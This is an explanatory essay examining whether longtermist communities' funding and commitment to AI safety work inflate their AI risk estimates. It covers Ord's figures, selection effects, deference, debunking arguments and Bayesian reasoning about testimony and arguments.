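# Whether longtermist communities' commitment to AI work inflates their AI risk forecasts

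## How AI became a longtermist priority, and what the charge of feedback says

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority or, in its strong version, the overriding one. Most organised longtermism developed within effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Most longtermist money now goes to work on artificial intelligence, mainly because many longtermists think AI has a sizeable chance of wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. Critics, many of them members of the movement, suspect that the commitment to AI work also raises these forecasts. A community committed to that work may attract people who think the risk is high, teach newcomers to think so, and make it awkward for anyone to conclude that it is low.

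EA took up other causes before AI. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, the podcast hosts Leah Pierson and Sophie Gibert trace its early reputation to global health, especially to GiveWell, which since 2007 has looked for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. The push towards the far future came partly from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought losing the last 1% would be far worse than losing the first 99%, because it would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. In 2021, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill noted that humanity has over 200,000 years ahead of it even if it lasts only as long as a typical mammal species. They estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point saves far more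 lives, in expectation, than the best charities that hand out bed nets against malaria.

### Ord's estimates

The best-known numbers come from *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia. Ord's February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, restates the main figures: 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord puts the total risk at one in six, or about 17%, and *Critical Review of The Precipice* points out that AI accounts for about ten of those percentage points.

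A risk estimate, informally called "P(doom)", is a stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, or sometimes extinction only, by a given date. Ord started from what he took to be the overall view of AI experts, that there is a roughly even chance of AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task arriving within the century. His risk estimate of 1 in 10 then implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if they do arrive. The estimate's scope is less clear. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), could not tell whether it includes, for example, AI that faithfully serves a malicious owner, or only AI that seizes power for itself.

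By 2024, Ord saw a lot of change in AI but no clear direction for the risk. Language models were not inherently agents, so the book's central scenario no longer applied directly, though Ord expected people to build agents out of them. Governments had started paying attention, and the largest technology companies had begun to race. Ord said the risk estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved that far. Estimates this coarse can stay the same even after a lot of good or bad news.

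### Why the priority leans on a forecast

The expected value of working against a risk is roughly a product:

value of the work = *p* × *f* × *V*

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *f* is the share of that probability the work removes, and *V* is the value at stake. The estimated value of the work is proportional to *p*, so if the true risk is 1 in 100 and people believe it is 1 in 10, they value the work at ten times what it is worth.

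The harm that does depends on what AI work competes with. On longtermist assumptions, *V* is so large that AI work is a better use of money than malaria nets at almost any *p*. Ord argued in the book that even a sceptic who put the risk at 1 in 100 should count it a key global priority. When AI is compared with other existential risks, *V* appears on both sides and cancels. If a budget would remove the same fraction of either risk, Ord's figures make AI work three times as valuable as pandemic work. If his AI figure were ten times lower, pandemic work would be slightly more than three times as valuable. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be off by a factor of three, and if only the AI estimate were three times too high, the two would tie. The AI estimate therefore matters more to the choice between AI and engineered viruses than to the choice between AI and malaria, even though much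 of the public argument concerns poverty.

A 2022 forecasting tournament supports this. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, report that the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. Yet when organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction at only 0.074%. Priorities depend on how risks compare with each other, so a person can think longtermists badly overestimate the danger from AI and still agree that it should get the next dollar.

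### From poverty to AI

Concern about AI came to EA from outside its poverty work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), first wanted to build advanced AI, then turned to making it safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the arguments their standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), which holds that a machine much more capable than people, with goals that differ from theirs, could take control of the future. David Thorstad, a Vanderbilt philosopher and critic of longtermism whom Pierson and Gibert interviewed, grants that real arguments support the case. He also points to a sociological cause, the ideas' descent from transhumanism, a tradition long focused on futuristic technology. This possibility complicates the charge of feedback, because an old interest in thinking machines could have produced both the high risk estimates and the priority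 given to AI without either one raising the other.

Institutions followed. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest EA funder, began building up the field of AI safety in 2015. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Thorstad describes three waves in the movement's attention: poverty and animals, then longtermism from about 2020, then AI more directly in 2024 and 2025. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), by 80,000 Hours, is an example of the third wave. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The organisation justified the shift with an AI timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, not of how dangerous it will be. It first spoke of AGI by 2030, then changed this to "within the next decade" in early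 2026 because its staff now put more weight on the years 2030 to 2035. It also conceded that people with other timelines, or other views of the danger, might reject the whole shift.

Longtermist funders now commit large sums to AI. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving reports AI safety commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants came to $65 million in 2025, so AI received about 84% of the two combined. AI's share is similar at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another longtermist funder. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the fund's 89 grantees by their website descriptions and attributes about $29 million of $34 million, or 86%, to AI. Jacco's *Historical EA funding data* found that Open Philanthropy's funding for AI had grown while its funding for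 other longtermist areas stayed about level.

The charge of feedback fits EA as a whole less well. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), complains that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. A week later, Otis Reid announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) that Coefficient Giving's support for GiveWell's picks would reach $4.5 billion over three years. If money does circle back to people who believe in the cause, it does so in the AI portfolio, not in malaria prevention. Members are also more divided than you would expect from the longtermist budgets. In Julie Pedersen and David Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, which drew on about 1,850 responses, 35% called AI a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty, which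 had been well ahead in 2015. Highly engaged respondents rated AI higher than less engaged ones did, perhaps because engagement persuades people, or because people who already care about AI are the ones who stay.

### The loop

The charge of feedback joins these facts into a circle:

1. Some people study the question and conclude that the risk from AI is high.
2. Their community therefore makes AI a priority.
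3. Money, courses and career advice bring in more people to work on it.
4. Those people write the papers, teach the newcomers and answer the expert surveys, so anyone who asks what informed people think hears mostly from them.
5. Newcomers set their own estimates partly by what they hear, and the next person to look finds even more informed people who think the risk is high.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a first grant of $250,000, in 2019, to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort under that name had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Funding is also concentrated, with Coefficient Giving supplying over 70% of what the main funders gave in 2025, according to the rough table in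 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

The effect of what people hear on what they estimate is harder to observe, but MichaelA described it from personal experience. Learning Ord's numbers moved MichaelA "quite significantly" towards them, since Ord was clearly intelligent and had thought about the matter for much longer. The post therefore lists MichaelA's independent impressions separately, meaning what the arguments alone would lead a person to believe. In the discussion below the post, MichaelA noted that later estimates close to Ord's might confirm his, or the people making them might simply have anchored on his.

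This feedback can enlarge an error without making it grow indefinitely. If each rise in the community's estimate leads to a further rise half as large, an initial error eventually doubles (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each further rise is only a tenth as large, the error grows by about 11%. A correct alarm would set off the same sequence, because people who discover a real danger also recruit, raise money and teach.

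Critics describe three mechanisms. Through *selection*, people who find the arguments convincing join and stay while the unconvinced leave, so the community's average estimate can rise without anyone changing their mind. Through *deference*, members adopt a view because someone else holds it, as MichaelA did openly and others may do without noticing. Through *motivated reasoning*, people weigh evidence in a way shaped by what they want to be true or what earns them salaries, grants and standing. The three can occur together, but each requires different evidence. Counting who leaves doesn't measure deference, for example, and selection could occur even in a sincere community with no money.

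### An early version: Matthews in 2015

The suspicion that longtermists' commitment to AI work feeds back into their forecasts is about as old as that commitment. In the summer of 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews attended the Effective Altruism Global conference on Google's campus in Mountain View and reported on it in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming, but he worried that EA was very white, very male and full of tech workers, and that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world. Several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison.

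The common reply to Matthews, reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), was that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk beats poverty relief, because 10^52 future people might depend on it. Even multiplied by one in a trillion trillion, that number leaves 10^28 expected lives. Matthews objected that this logic could defend just about anything. His objection is a good one, but it doesn't fit well with the charge of inflation, because people who argue this way don't need a high estimate. Ryan Carey, in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, answered that MIRI had disowned such reasoning years before and that the chances of doing useful work were nowhere near that small. His defence does depend on the estimates, so inflated estimates would weaken it.

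On bias, Carey protested that critics would call people worried about AI uninformed if they had no computer scientists among them, and self-serving if they did. Robert Wiblin, in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves* (2015), disputed the facts. He wrote that the early adopters were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that computer scientists had, if anything, resisted the idea. He added that the belief was not flattering, since most early believers saw no solution and no part for themselves in finding one. This is a fair answer for the first converts, but it applies less to people who join now, when the field offers them training, a salary and colleagues. Other EA figures took a softer line in *Effective altruism is a big tent* and urged the movement to take the criticisms seriously. Matthews has since joined Coefficient Giving, where he works in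 its fund for abundance and growth.

Matthews attacked the priority without giving a probability of his own, but later critics have challenged the estimates themselves. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp write that estimates of AI risk now appear in philosophers' work "seemingly in the service of concrete agenda-setting goals". This is the part of the feedback loop in which the priority shapes the estimate. They argue that such probabilities are personal judgments about unprecedented events, which is true, but low estimates are just as subjective as high ones.

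### Higher, unreliable, or too high

People who argue about this often run together three claims that need different evidence.

One is that longtermists' estimates are higher than other people's. The tournament results weakly suggest this, with 3% from AI experts against 0.38% from superforecasters, though the experts were not a sample of longtermists. Hadshar cautions that comparing Ord's 10% with the 0.38% would exaggerate the gap, because Ord's estimate covers more than extinction and runs to 2120. In any case, a gap between two groups' estimates does not show which group is wrong.

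Another version of the charge is that an unreliable process produced the estimates. If a hundred people say 10% because Ord said 10%, their agreement adds little information to his opinion. Everybody should then be less confident in the figure, though it may still be right or too low.

Only the claim that the estimates are too high is a claim of inflation, and it is by far the hardest to establish. Nobody can observe the probability of an event that happens at most once, and a commenter on MichaelA's post noted that Ord's list has too few events to test his probabilities. "Too high" therefore has to mean higher than the available evidence supports. To show that bias made the estimates too high, a critic needs a mechanism that actually operates, raises estimates on balance, and raises them enough to matter. Wiblin asked for evidence of this last point in 2015, arguing that biases run in both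 directions and that listing them can't resolve the question until someone measures their size. If the community's habits had inflated Ord's figure by a third, the bias would be real, but the corrected risk would be about 1 in 13, still the largest on his list.

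## When the origin of a belief is a reason to doubt it

Critics who suspect feedback mostly argue from where the estimates came from, and say little about the technology. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It explains why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true, and concludes that their holding it is poor evidence. Applied to AI risk, it has four steps:

1. Selection, deference and motivated reasoning shaped the community's risk estimates.
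2. These processes would have produced high estimates whether or not the risk is high.
3. The community's high estimates are therefore weak evidence that the risk is high.
4. Anyone who relied on them should move towards what the other evidence supports.

### Causes that are not reasons

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that the baby's name is Owen. Debunking arguments are about causes that don't support the belief. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as something that affected a person's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

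Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. Cohen later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, truths of meaning and truths of fact), while Harvard students tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

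Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous, but wouldn't if their university had had no EA group, is in a similar position. On the EA Forum, *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* complains that effective altruists don't appreciate how qualitative many of their arguments are, or how badly that combines with selection effects. Its examples include claims about what future AI agents will be able to do. The complaint is reasonable, since social influence can sway beliefs more when nobody can calculate the answer.

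Irrelevant influences shape almost every belief, and Vavova points out that if this alone made beliefs irrational, hardly any would be rational. A critic who shows that selection or deference shaped the estimates has therefore established only the first step of an argument for doubting them, and few people would deny that step.

### Would the estimates be high anyway?

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that the estimates would be high even if the risk were low. Vavova tests this kind of claim with a thought experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients, and become convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data as evidence that the therapy works, but they can't tell you whether you were one of them.

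You should now be less confident. You can't defend your belief by replying that pet therapy does work, so you must have seen the unprimed video. The experimenter might have been primed too, but has no particular reason to think so and needn't worry. You do have a reason, and it makes your error probable rather than just possible.

Vavova draws a general rule from such cases, that you should revise a belief to the extent that you have good *independent* reason to think you are mistaken. An independent reason relies on neither the disputed belief nor the arguments for it. Vavova rejects the stricter rule that you must revise a belief unless you can independently show that you are reliable. Nobody can independently show that they are not a brain in a vat, so the stricter rule would undermine nearly everything we believe. Under Vavova's rule, critics of longtermists' AI risk forecasts need evidence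 that a distortion is likely, and it is not enough to say that longtermists can't prove themselves unbiased.

Cohen had reason to doubt his belief because of its origin. He thought Oxford and Harvard trained philosophers equally well, yet the school a student attended predicted the student's opinion on the analytic/synthetic distinction. If the question has a correct answer, one school's students were wrong, and Cohen had no independent reason to think it was Harvard's. The gap between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament looks similar, but the experts know more about AI and the superforecasters have a better forecasting record, so either group could claim to be better placed to judge.

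Vavova also imagines a version in which Cohen has less reason to doubt his belief. If Quine, at Harvard, had been charismatic and Ayer, at Oxford, dull, Cohen could reasonably have suspected that charisma had swayed the Harvard students rather than him. Similarly, it matters whether the social pressure towards alarm inside the longtermist community is stronger than the pressure towards complacency outside it. Researchers can study that without first determining how dangerous AI is.

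White argues that irrelevant influences on our beliefs worry us only because they point to disagreement among capable people. Vavova replies that people brainwashed by a dictator have reason to doubt their beliefs even if nobody disagrees with them. Vavova's view fits AI risk better, because if doubters leave the field, the remaining specialists will agree with each other, and anyone who looks only for disagreement will be reassured.

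### How much a worried community should move you

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows how much the second step matters:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the risk is high ÷ chance of the evidence if the risk is low)

Suppose you start with a 10% chance (odds of 1:9) that the risk from AI is high. This 10% is unrelated to Ord's 1 in 10. You then learn that a community of intelligent people is very worried about AI. You think such a community would arise with probability 0.9 if the risk is high.

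- If it would arise with probability only 0.1 when the risk is low, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The odds rise from 1:9 to 9:9, or 50%.
- If it would arise with probability 0.6 when the risk is low, the ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. The odds rise to 1.5:9, or about 14%.

To turn these into risk estimates, suppose that "high" means a 20% chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1%. Your overall estimate was 2.9% before you heard of the community. The first ratio raises it to 10.5%, and the second to only 3.7%. Two people who disagree only about how easily a false alarm attracts a following can therefore reach estimates that differ by almost a factor of three.

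Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes the reasoning behind such updates. We notice that people believe something, judge that its truth is part of the best explanation for their belief, and conclude that it is probably true. Klement's example is someone who is sure that the 2004 Olympics will be in Athens but doesn't remember learning it. The obvious explanation is a forgotten news report, so the conviction is decent evidence. A competing explanation of where the belief came from can defeat the inference, and the figure of 0.6 expresses such an explanation as a number.

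Even if the rival story made a worried community equally likely whether the risk is high or low, the ratio would be 1 and you would stay at 10%. You would fall below 10% only if worried communities were more common when the risk is low, and it is hard to see why they would be. Klement makes the same point about unreliable sources in general. A magic eight-ball gives the right answer to half of all yes-or-no questions, so learning that someone consulted one is no evidence that they are wrong. A source counts against a belief only if it is wrong more often than right, and few sources are. After the fourth step, your estimate therefore depends on the other evidence, which may support a low estimate or a high one.

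How to correct an estimate also depends on how the process distorted it. If the community's habits add a third to the estimates its members would otherwise give, we can remove that addition, but if its members would have said 10% whatever the facts, we should ignore the figure. Vavova adds that people sometimes know that something has influenced them without knowing how, and may then be unable to correct for it at all.

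Nobody knows whether 0.1 or 0.6 is closer to the truth. We could count how often large, clever movements have formed around dangers that turned out to be small, but people would disagree about which movements are comparable. The answer also depends on how we describe the evidence. Almost any powerful technology would worry some group, so the existence of a worried group is weak evidence of danger. But worry among the people who design the systems might be rarer if the risk were low.

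The starting odds can also cause errors if they already include the community's opinion. MichaelA, for example, moved towards Ord's numbers on learning them. Someone who did the same, but then forgot and treated the result as their starting odds, would count Ord's opinion again on hearing that longtermists are worried. Discounting the community's opinion at that point would remove only the second count.

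### Testimony and arguments

All of this concerns testimony, meaning the fact that certain people are worried. Their arguments are separate evidence. Yudkowsky, in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008), observes that we trust a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue because we know how its program searches for moves and we can't evaluate all the possible continuations ourselves. A grandmaster who can follow the line of play has less need to know where the move came from.

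Suppose you work through an argument for AI risk and judge that it is four times as likely to look this sound if the risk is high as if it is low. That raises your odds of high risk from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. Learning that the community selected its own members doesn't change those odds. If this argument is what worries the community, you also shouldn't multiply the odds by a further 9 because it is worried, since that would count the same evidence twice.

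But checking an argument yourself does not fully protect you. The person in the pet therapy experiment did read the data, but the priming distorted how they read it. Cohen, too, knew the arguments on both sides. If you learned in an EA reading group which assumptions to find plausible, your verdict on the argument is partly the group's, and you have more reason to discount it than a reader who learned their standards elsewhere. The community may also have influenced which arguments reached you.

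People in this position may have good reason to worry about their estimate without having enough reason to drop it. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that the worry gives a person practical reason to investigate further. This is sensible advice for AI risk, since asking able people trained outside longtermist communities to check the main arguments would cost a tiny fraction of what longtermist funders already spend on AI.

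### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against judging a belief by its origin, a mistake they call the genetic fallacy. Klement imagines a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she would otherwise lose her seat. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. Similarly, a researcher who would lose a salary by deciding that AI is safe may still be right that AI is unsafe.

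The philosopher Ronald Dworkin went further, Vavova reports. He held that good reasons remain good however you came to appreciate them, and that you can count yourself lucky if your upbringing inclined you towards the truth. Vavova objects that, by this reasoning, someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe Portland is the capital of Maine could carry on believing it.

Yudkowsky, who helped start the community under suspicion, takes a position between these. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since confirmed it so thoroughly that the dream no longer matters. Where the evidence is less clear, Yudkowsky thinks we need to consider where ideas came from and whether we can trust the motives of those who spread them. He still puts technical arguments first where they exist. He also warns that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence",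 so finding a bad source for a claim is no reason to believe the opposite.

By this standard, the origins of beliefs about AI risk matter, because no experiment has settled the chance of an existential catastrophe as experiments settled the structure of benzene. It is a fallacy to argue that the community is biased and the risk is therefore low, but not to argue only that the community's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

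A milder defence is that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so a person who says 20% is not irrational merely because they would have said 1% among different peers. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards, for example through wishful thinking, and that an irrelevant influence may be a sign that they have. The defence also makes the estimates less useful to cite, because if careful people can reach either 1% or 20% from the same evidence, we learn little about the risk from one person's estimate.

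### Sceptics have histories too

People who play down the danger may also be biased. AI companies pay their staff to make AI more capable, and the staff would find it unpleasant to believe that their work might end in catastrophe. AI's cultural critics face social pressure. According to joshdmay, in *Why smart people make weak arguments*, opposing AI has become a way to show moral seriousness and solidarity in polarised circles. joshdmay adds that pointing this out doesn't refute the critics' arguments about unreliable chatbots, energy use or training data.

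Most of us are also poor judges of which side has been debunked. In an experiment described in *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”*, an appeal to abnormal functioning made people more sceptical of a scientific explanation for one of their own beliefs, but less sceptical of an explanation for a belief they opposed. Anyone who finds it obvious that longtermists have talked each other into their fears, or that AI engineers are in denial, should check whether they already disagreed with that group.

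But bias among sceptics doesn't make the worried community's testimony better evidence. Suppose confident, unworried AI builders would exist with probability 0.9 if the risk is low and 0.8 if it is high. Their existence then lowers the 14% in the earlier example to about 13%. Neither camp's opinion is then strong evidence, so forecasts have to rest mostly on the arguments. People who speak against their own interests are an exception. A warning is harder to explain away when it comes from someone paid to build AI than from someone paid to study its dangers, and the same goes for reassurance from a safety researcher.

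### Every field selects its own members

Cardiologists chose cardiology, learned it from other cardiologists, and earn their living treating heart disease. If that were enough to dismiss their views on hearts, we would have to dismiss experts in every field. Under Vavova's rule, it isn't enough, because the way a field selects its members shows only that a distortion is possible, and we need a reason to think it probable.

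The origin of specialists' beliefs is more of a reason for doubt in AI safety than in cardiology. Many people enter AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, whereas medical students rarely choose cardiology because they hold a disputed opinion about how common heart disease is. Cardiologists also get feedback on their judgments, because they find out whether their patients recover. Philosophy of religion is a closer comparison to AI safety. Believers are more likely to take up the subject, so a majority of believers among its specialists would be weak evidence that God exists.

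AI safety researchers get this kind of feedback on some questions, such as how current models behave and how soon a given capability arrives, but not on the probability of an existential catastrophe. The objection that the argument proves too much is therefore a fairly good defense of their knowledge of AI systems, but a much weaker defense of their risk estimates.

### What each explanation predicts

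Insiders may give higher estimates because they know more, and we need evidence to distinguish this explanation from the three mechanisms. A gap between insiders' and outsiders' estimates doesn't help, because we would expect one under all four explanations. Rising estimates among newcomers are also ambiguous, since the newcomers could be learning or deferring to other members.

*Do we underuse the genetic heuristic*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes doubting certain people's reliability from trying to infer irrational thinking from what someone has said. Reliability is easier to test, because it shows up in a forecasting record. Estimates of other risks are useful because, if AI specialists also rate nuclear war as more dangerous than nuclear specialists do, their knowledge of AI can't explain that difference.

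| Explanation | Group differences | Updating | Accuracy | Estimates of other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Members gave high estimates before they joined; leavers give lower ones than stayers | Individuals change little; the average shifts as people come and go | Insiders' forecasts err towards danger | High in general if alarm of any kind draws people in; ordinary if only AI does |
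| Deference | Insiders cluster around a few respected people's figures | Many move when those few move, without new evidence | Insiders share the same errors | Also cluster around the same people's figures |
| Motivated reasoning | Estimates rise with what a person would lose by giving a low one | Alarming news moves people more than reassuring news | Forecasts err towards danger, most of all where the case for the work depends on them | Lower for risks that compete with AI for money and attention |
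| Insiders know more | Estimates rise with knowledge of AI, even outside the community | Outsiders move towards insiders as they learn more | Insiders do better on AI questions that have come due | Similar to those of other informed people |

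## How selection of people, arguments and threats could raise estimates

Selection can raise a community's risk estimates even if every member reasons carefully, thinks independently and has nothing to gain from the answer. It can act on who joins, which arguments people write down, and which dangers they study. It is easy to show in theory that each effect could be large, but much harder to tell how large each one is for AI.

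### Who joins

Suppose a large number of people hear the case for AI risk, and each makes an honest estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Half of them say less than 1% and half say more. Their estimates vary so widely that they are easier to compare in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). On that scale, 0.1% is as far from 1% as 1% is from about 9%. Suppose also that the log-odds follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 2, so that about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 0.14% and 7%.

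Everyone above 5% now joins the AI safety community, and everyone else goes back to what they were doing.

1. In log-odds, 1% is −4.60 and 5% is −2.94. The cut-off is therefore 1.65 above the middle of the curve, or 0.83 standard deviations.
2. About 20% of a normal curve lies above that point, so about 20% of the people join.
3. Half of those members, or 10% of everyone who heard the case, lie above the members' median. That puts the median 1.27 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, at a log-odds of −2.06, which is a probability of about 11%.

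The people who stay out have a median estimate of 0.6%, so the two groups' typical estimates differ almost twentyfold even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly.

Selection can raise the members' median even without a sharp cut-off. If a person's chance of joining doubles whenever the odds they give to catastrophe quadruple, the members' median is still about 7%. If people disagree less, with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2, only about 5% of them clear the original 5% cut-off, and their median is just under 7%. Selection therefore separates members from outsiders most on questions where people disagree most, as they do about AI.

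Selection also continues after people join, because members whose estimates fall towards 1% have less reason to stay than members whose estimates rise.

We can't tell from this model which group is right, because none of its figures depends on how dangerous AI is. Suppose the evidence, properly weighed, supports 1%, and people differ only because of random errors. The members are then the people who happened to err upwards, and their typical estimate is about eleven times too high. Or suppose the evidence supports 11%, and most people who hear it give a much lower figure because it reminds them of science fiction. The members are then the people who judged the evidence best. Both explanations produce the same 20%, 11% and 0.6%. To choose between them, we would need to know whether the traits that lead people to high estimates also make them more accurate.

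A member who finds the first story likelier should move their estimate towards the median estimate of everyone who heard the case, but nobody records that median. People who are unconvinced and lose interest rarely publish an estimate, and the same selection may affect who answers an expert survey or signs up for a forecasting tournament. Readers can also screen out sceptics by taking the seemingly prudent step of listening only to people who have shown that they can reason seriously about strange futures, because someone who thinks the danger is remote has little reason to spend years showing that.

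Some early believers weren't drawn to the subject by alarm. Yudkowsky, for example, began by trying to build advanced AI. The model fits people who joined after a worried community had formed.

### The case that sceptics don't write

People who stay out of longtermist communities don't contribute their objections. This concerned the forecaster Nuño Sempere, who wrote *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023). He argued that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community had put the same effort into finding arguments against.

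Sempere quotes a discussion among members of Samotsvety, his forecasting team, that compares the debate over AI risk to Christian apologetics. Many more people defend Christianity full time than attack it full time, so the defenders have answers to every common objection, and their opponents often don't know these answers exist. A fair-minded person who ends up among apologists, Marxists or libertarians will sincerely feel that the group's side wins the arguments. Sempere adds that he took a while to understand Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence, and then to see why they fail.

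The discussion also includes the counterexample of evolution, whose defenders have long lists of rebuttals to creationists and are right. A one-sided set of arguments is therefore no sign that a view is false, but it does mean that believers learn less than they think from finding that their side has the better arguments. One participant thought it more informative to ask whether people tend to move towards the view as they learn more.

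*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reposts an explanation by the economist Philip Trammell of how successive rounds of argument filter people. People meet an unusual claim and hear a first round of arguments. How compelling each person finds them depends on the arguments' true strength plus a random error that averages zero. People who aren't impressed drop out. The rest raise objections, hear a second round in reply, and so on, so the only people who hear the deeper arguments are those persuaded by the earlier ones.

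Suppose an argument has five steps, and 80% of the listeners who reach each step accept it. Out of 1,000 people, 200 leave at the first step, 160 at the second, 128 at the third, 102 at the fourth and 82 at the fifth, which leaves 328 believers. Among the 410 people who reach the last step, 80% believe the conclusion, compared with about a third of the original audience.

The believers will also feel more confident than they should. Each sceptic rejected one particular step that most people who have considered it accept, so believers can truthfully say of any one sceptic's objection that few informed people share it. Sempere had heard people worried about AI describe something similar, where each newcomer has their own reason for rejecting the argument and has to be persuaded individually. Long arguments built on vague concepts are especially prone to this because they give people many steps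 to reject. Sempere also distrusted such arguments because many early ones were about AI designs quite unlike today's neural networks.

The 672 doubters don't form a united opposition, because someone who leaves at the first step never studies the fifth, and nobody has a motive to spend years combining the scattered objections into one good case. Participants in the Samotsvety discussion reached the same conclusion. They thought that people unpersuaded by the argument, if pressed, probably wouldn't give very strong reasons, and the worried community would have good answers. But if those people had to work on their reasons for years, they might do much better. The participants had in mind neuroscientists who doubted that larger networks would be enough, engineers who found progress slow, and policy specialists who expected AI to be safe by default. Fast progress has weakened the first two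 doubts, but it doesn't by itself answer the third, which is about danger.

The commenter 1a3orn noticed that under Trammell's account, which Noosphere89 quotes, a movement with weaker opening arguments should face fewer objections to its later ones, because it loses its critics sooner. Email fraudsters benefit from the same effect when they open with an implausible story, since only credulous people reply.

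There is some sign that academic work neglects sceptical arguments. The philosophy paper *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* observes that scepticism has received wide media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. It reconstructs three common sceptical arguments to assess them. One is that talk of extinction distracts from current problems, which could be true whether the risk is 10% or one in a million.

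### Replies to Sempere

In a comment below the essay, a member of MIRI's communications staff replied that the selection of arguments doesn't matter much, because effective altruists look for flaws in their own arguments more than apologists do. The commenter added that the debate is old, and that a tenfold imbalance of effort matters less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth. The commenter also argued that the strongest filter may favor arguments against AI risk. Machine learning researchers outnumber people who study existential risk, the public treats them as the experts, and they have their own reasons to argue that their field isn't dangerous.

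Sempere answered that this person worked in communications for MIRI, whereas nobody draws a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to argue the opposite. The MIRI employee replied that in 2018 they had published a list of reasons to worry less, and complained that an organisation can't win if people discount its view when it argues a lot and doubt its seriousness when it argues little. Sempere said he wasn't alleging dishonesty, since medieval theologians produced many proofs of God without any conspiracy. He would still change his mind in response to experiments or a mathematical proof, but he gave much less weight to fuzzy arguments that had come through the selection filter.

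The point about diminishing returns applies well to objections that a clever person can think of in an afternoon. It is weaker for objections that take years to develop, which are mostly the ones the filter removes. As an example, another commenter noted that people who describe an AI taking over with engineered pathogens or nanotechnology often say little about how it would get the materials and a laboratory, check its designs, and cope with people trying to stop it. A thorough study of these obstacles could move estimates in either direction, but someone who finds the stories silly is unlikely to do one.

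The quality of existing criticism doesn't settle much either. Raemon, a commenter on Noosphere89's post, became more convinced of the danger over about four years, partly because the critics he read didn't seem to understand the main points. Noosphere89 agreed that this was evidence, but thought it was weak. Poor criticism is likely whether or not the case for AI risk is sound, because a sound case is hard to criticize well, and most of the people who could write good criticism of an unsound one will have moved on to other things. By Bayes' rule, then, poor criticism shouldn't change anyone's estimate much.

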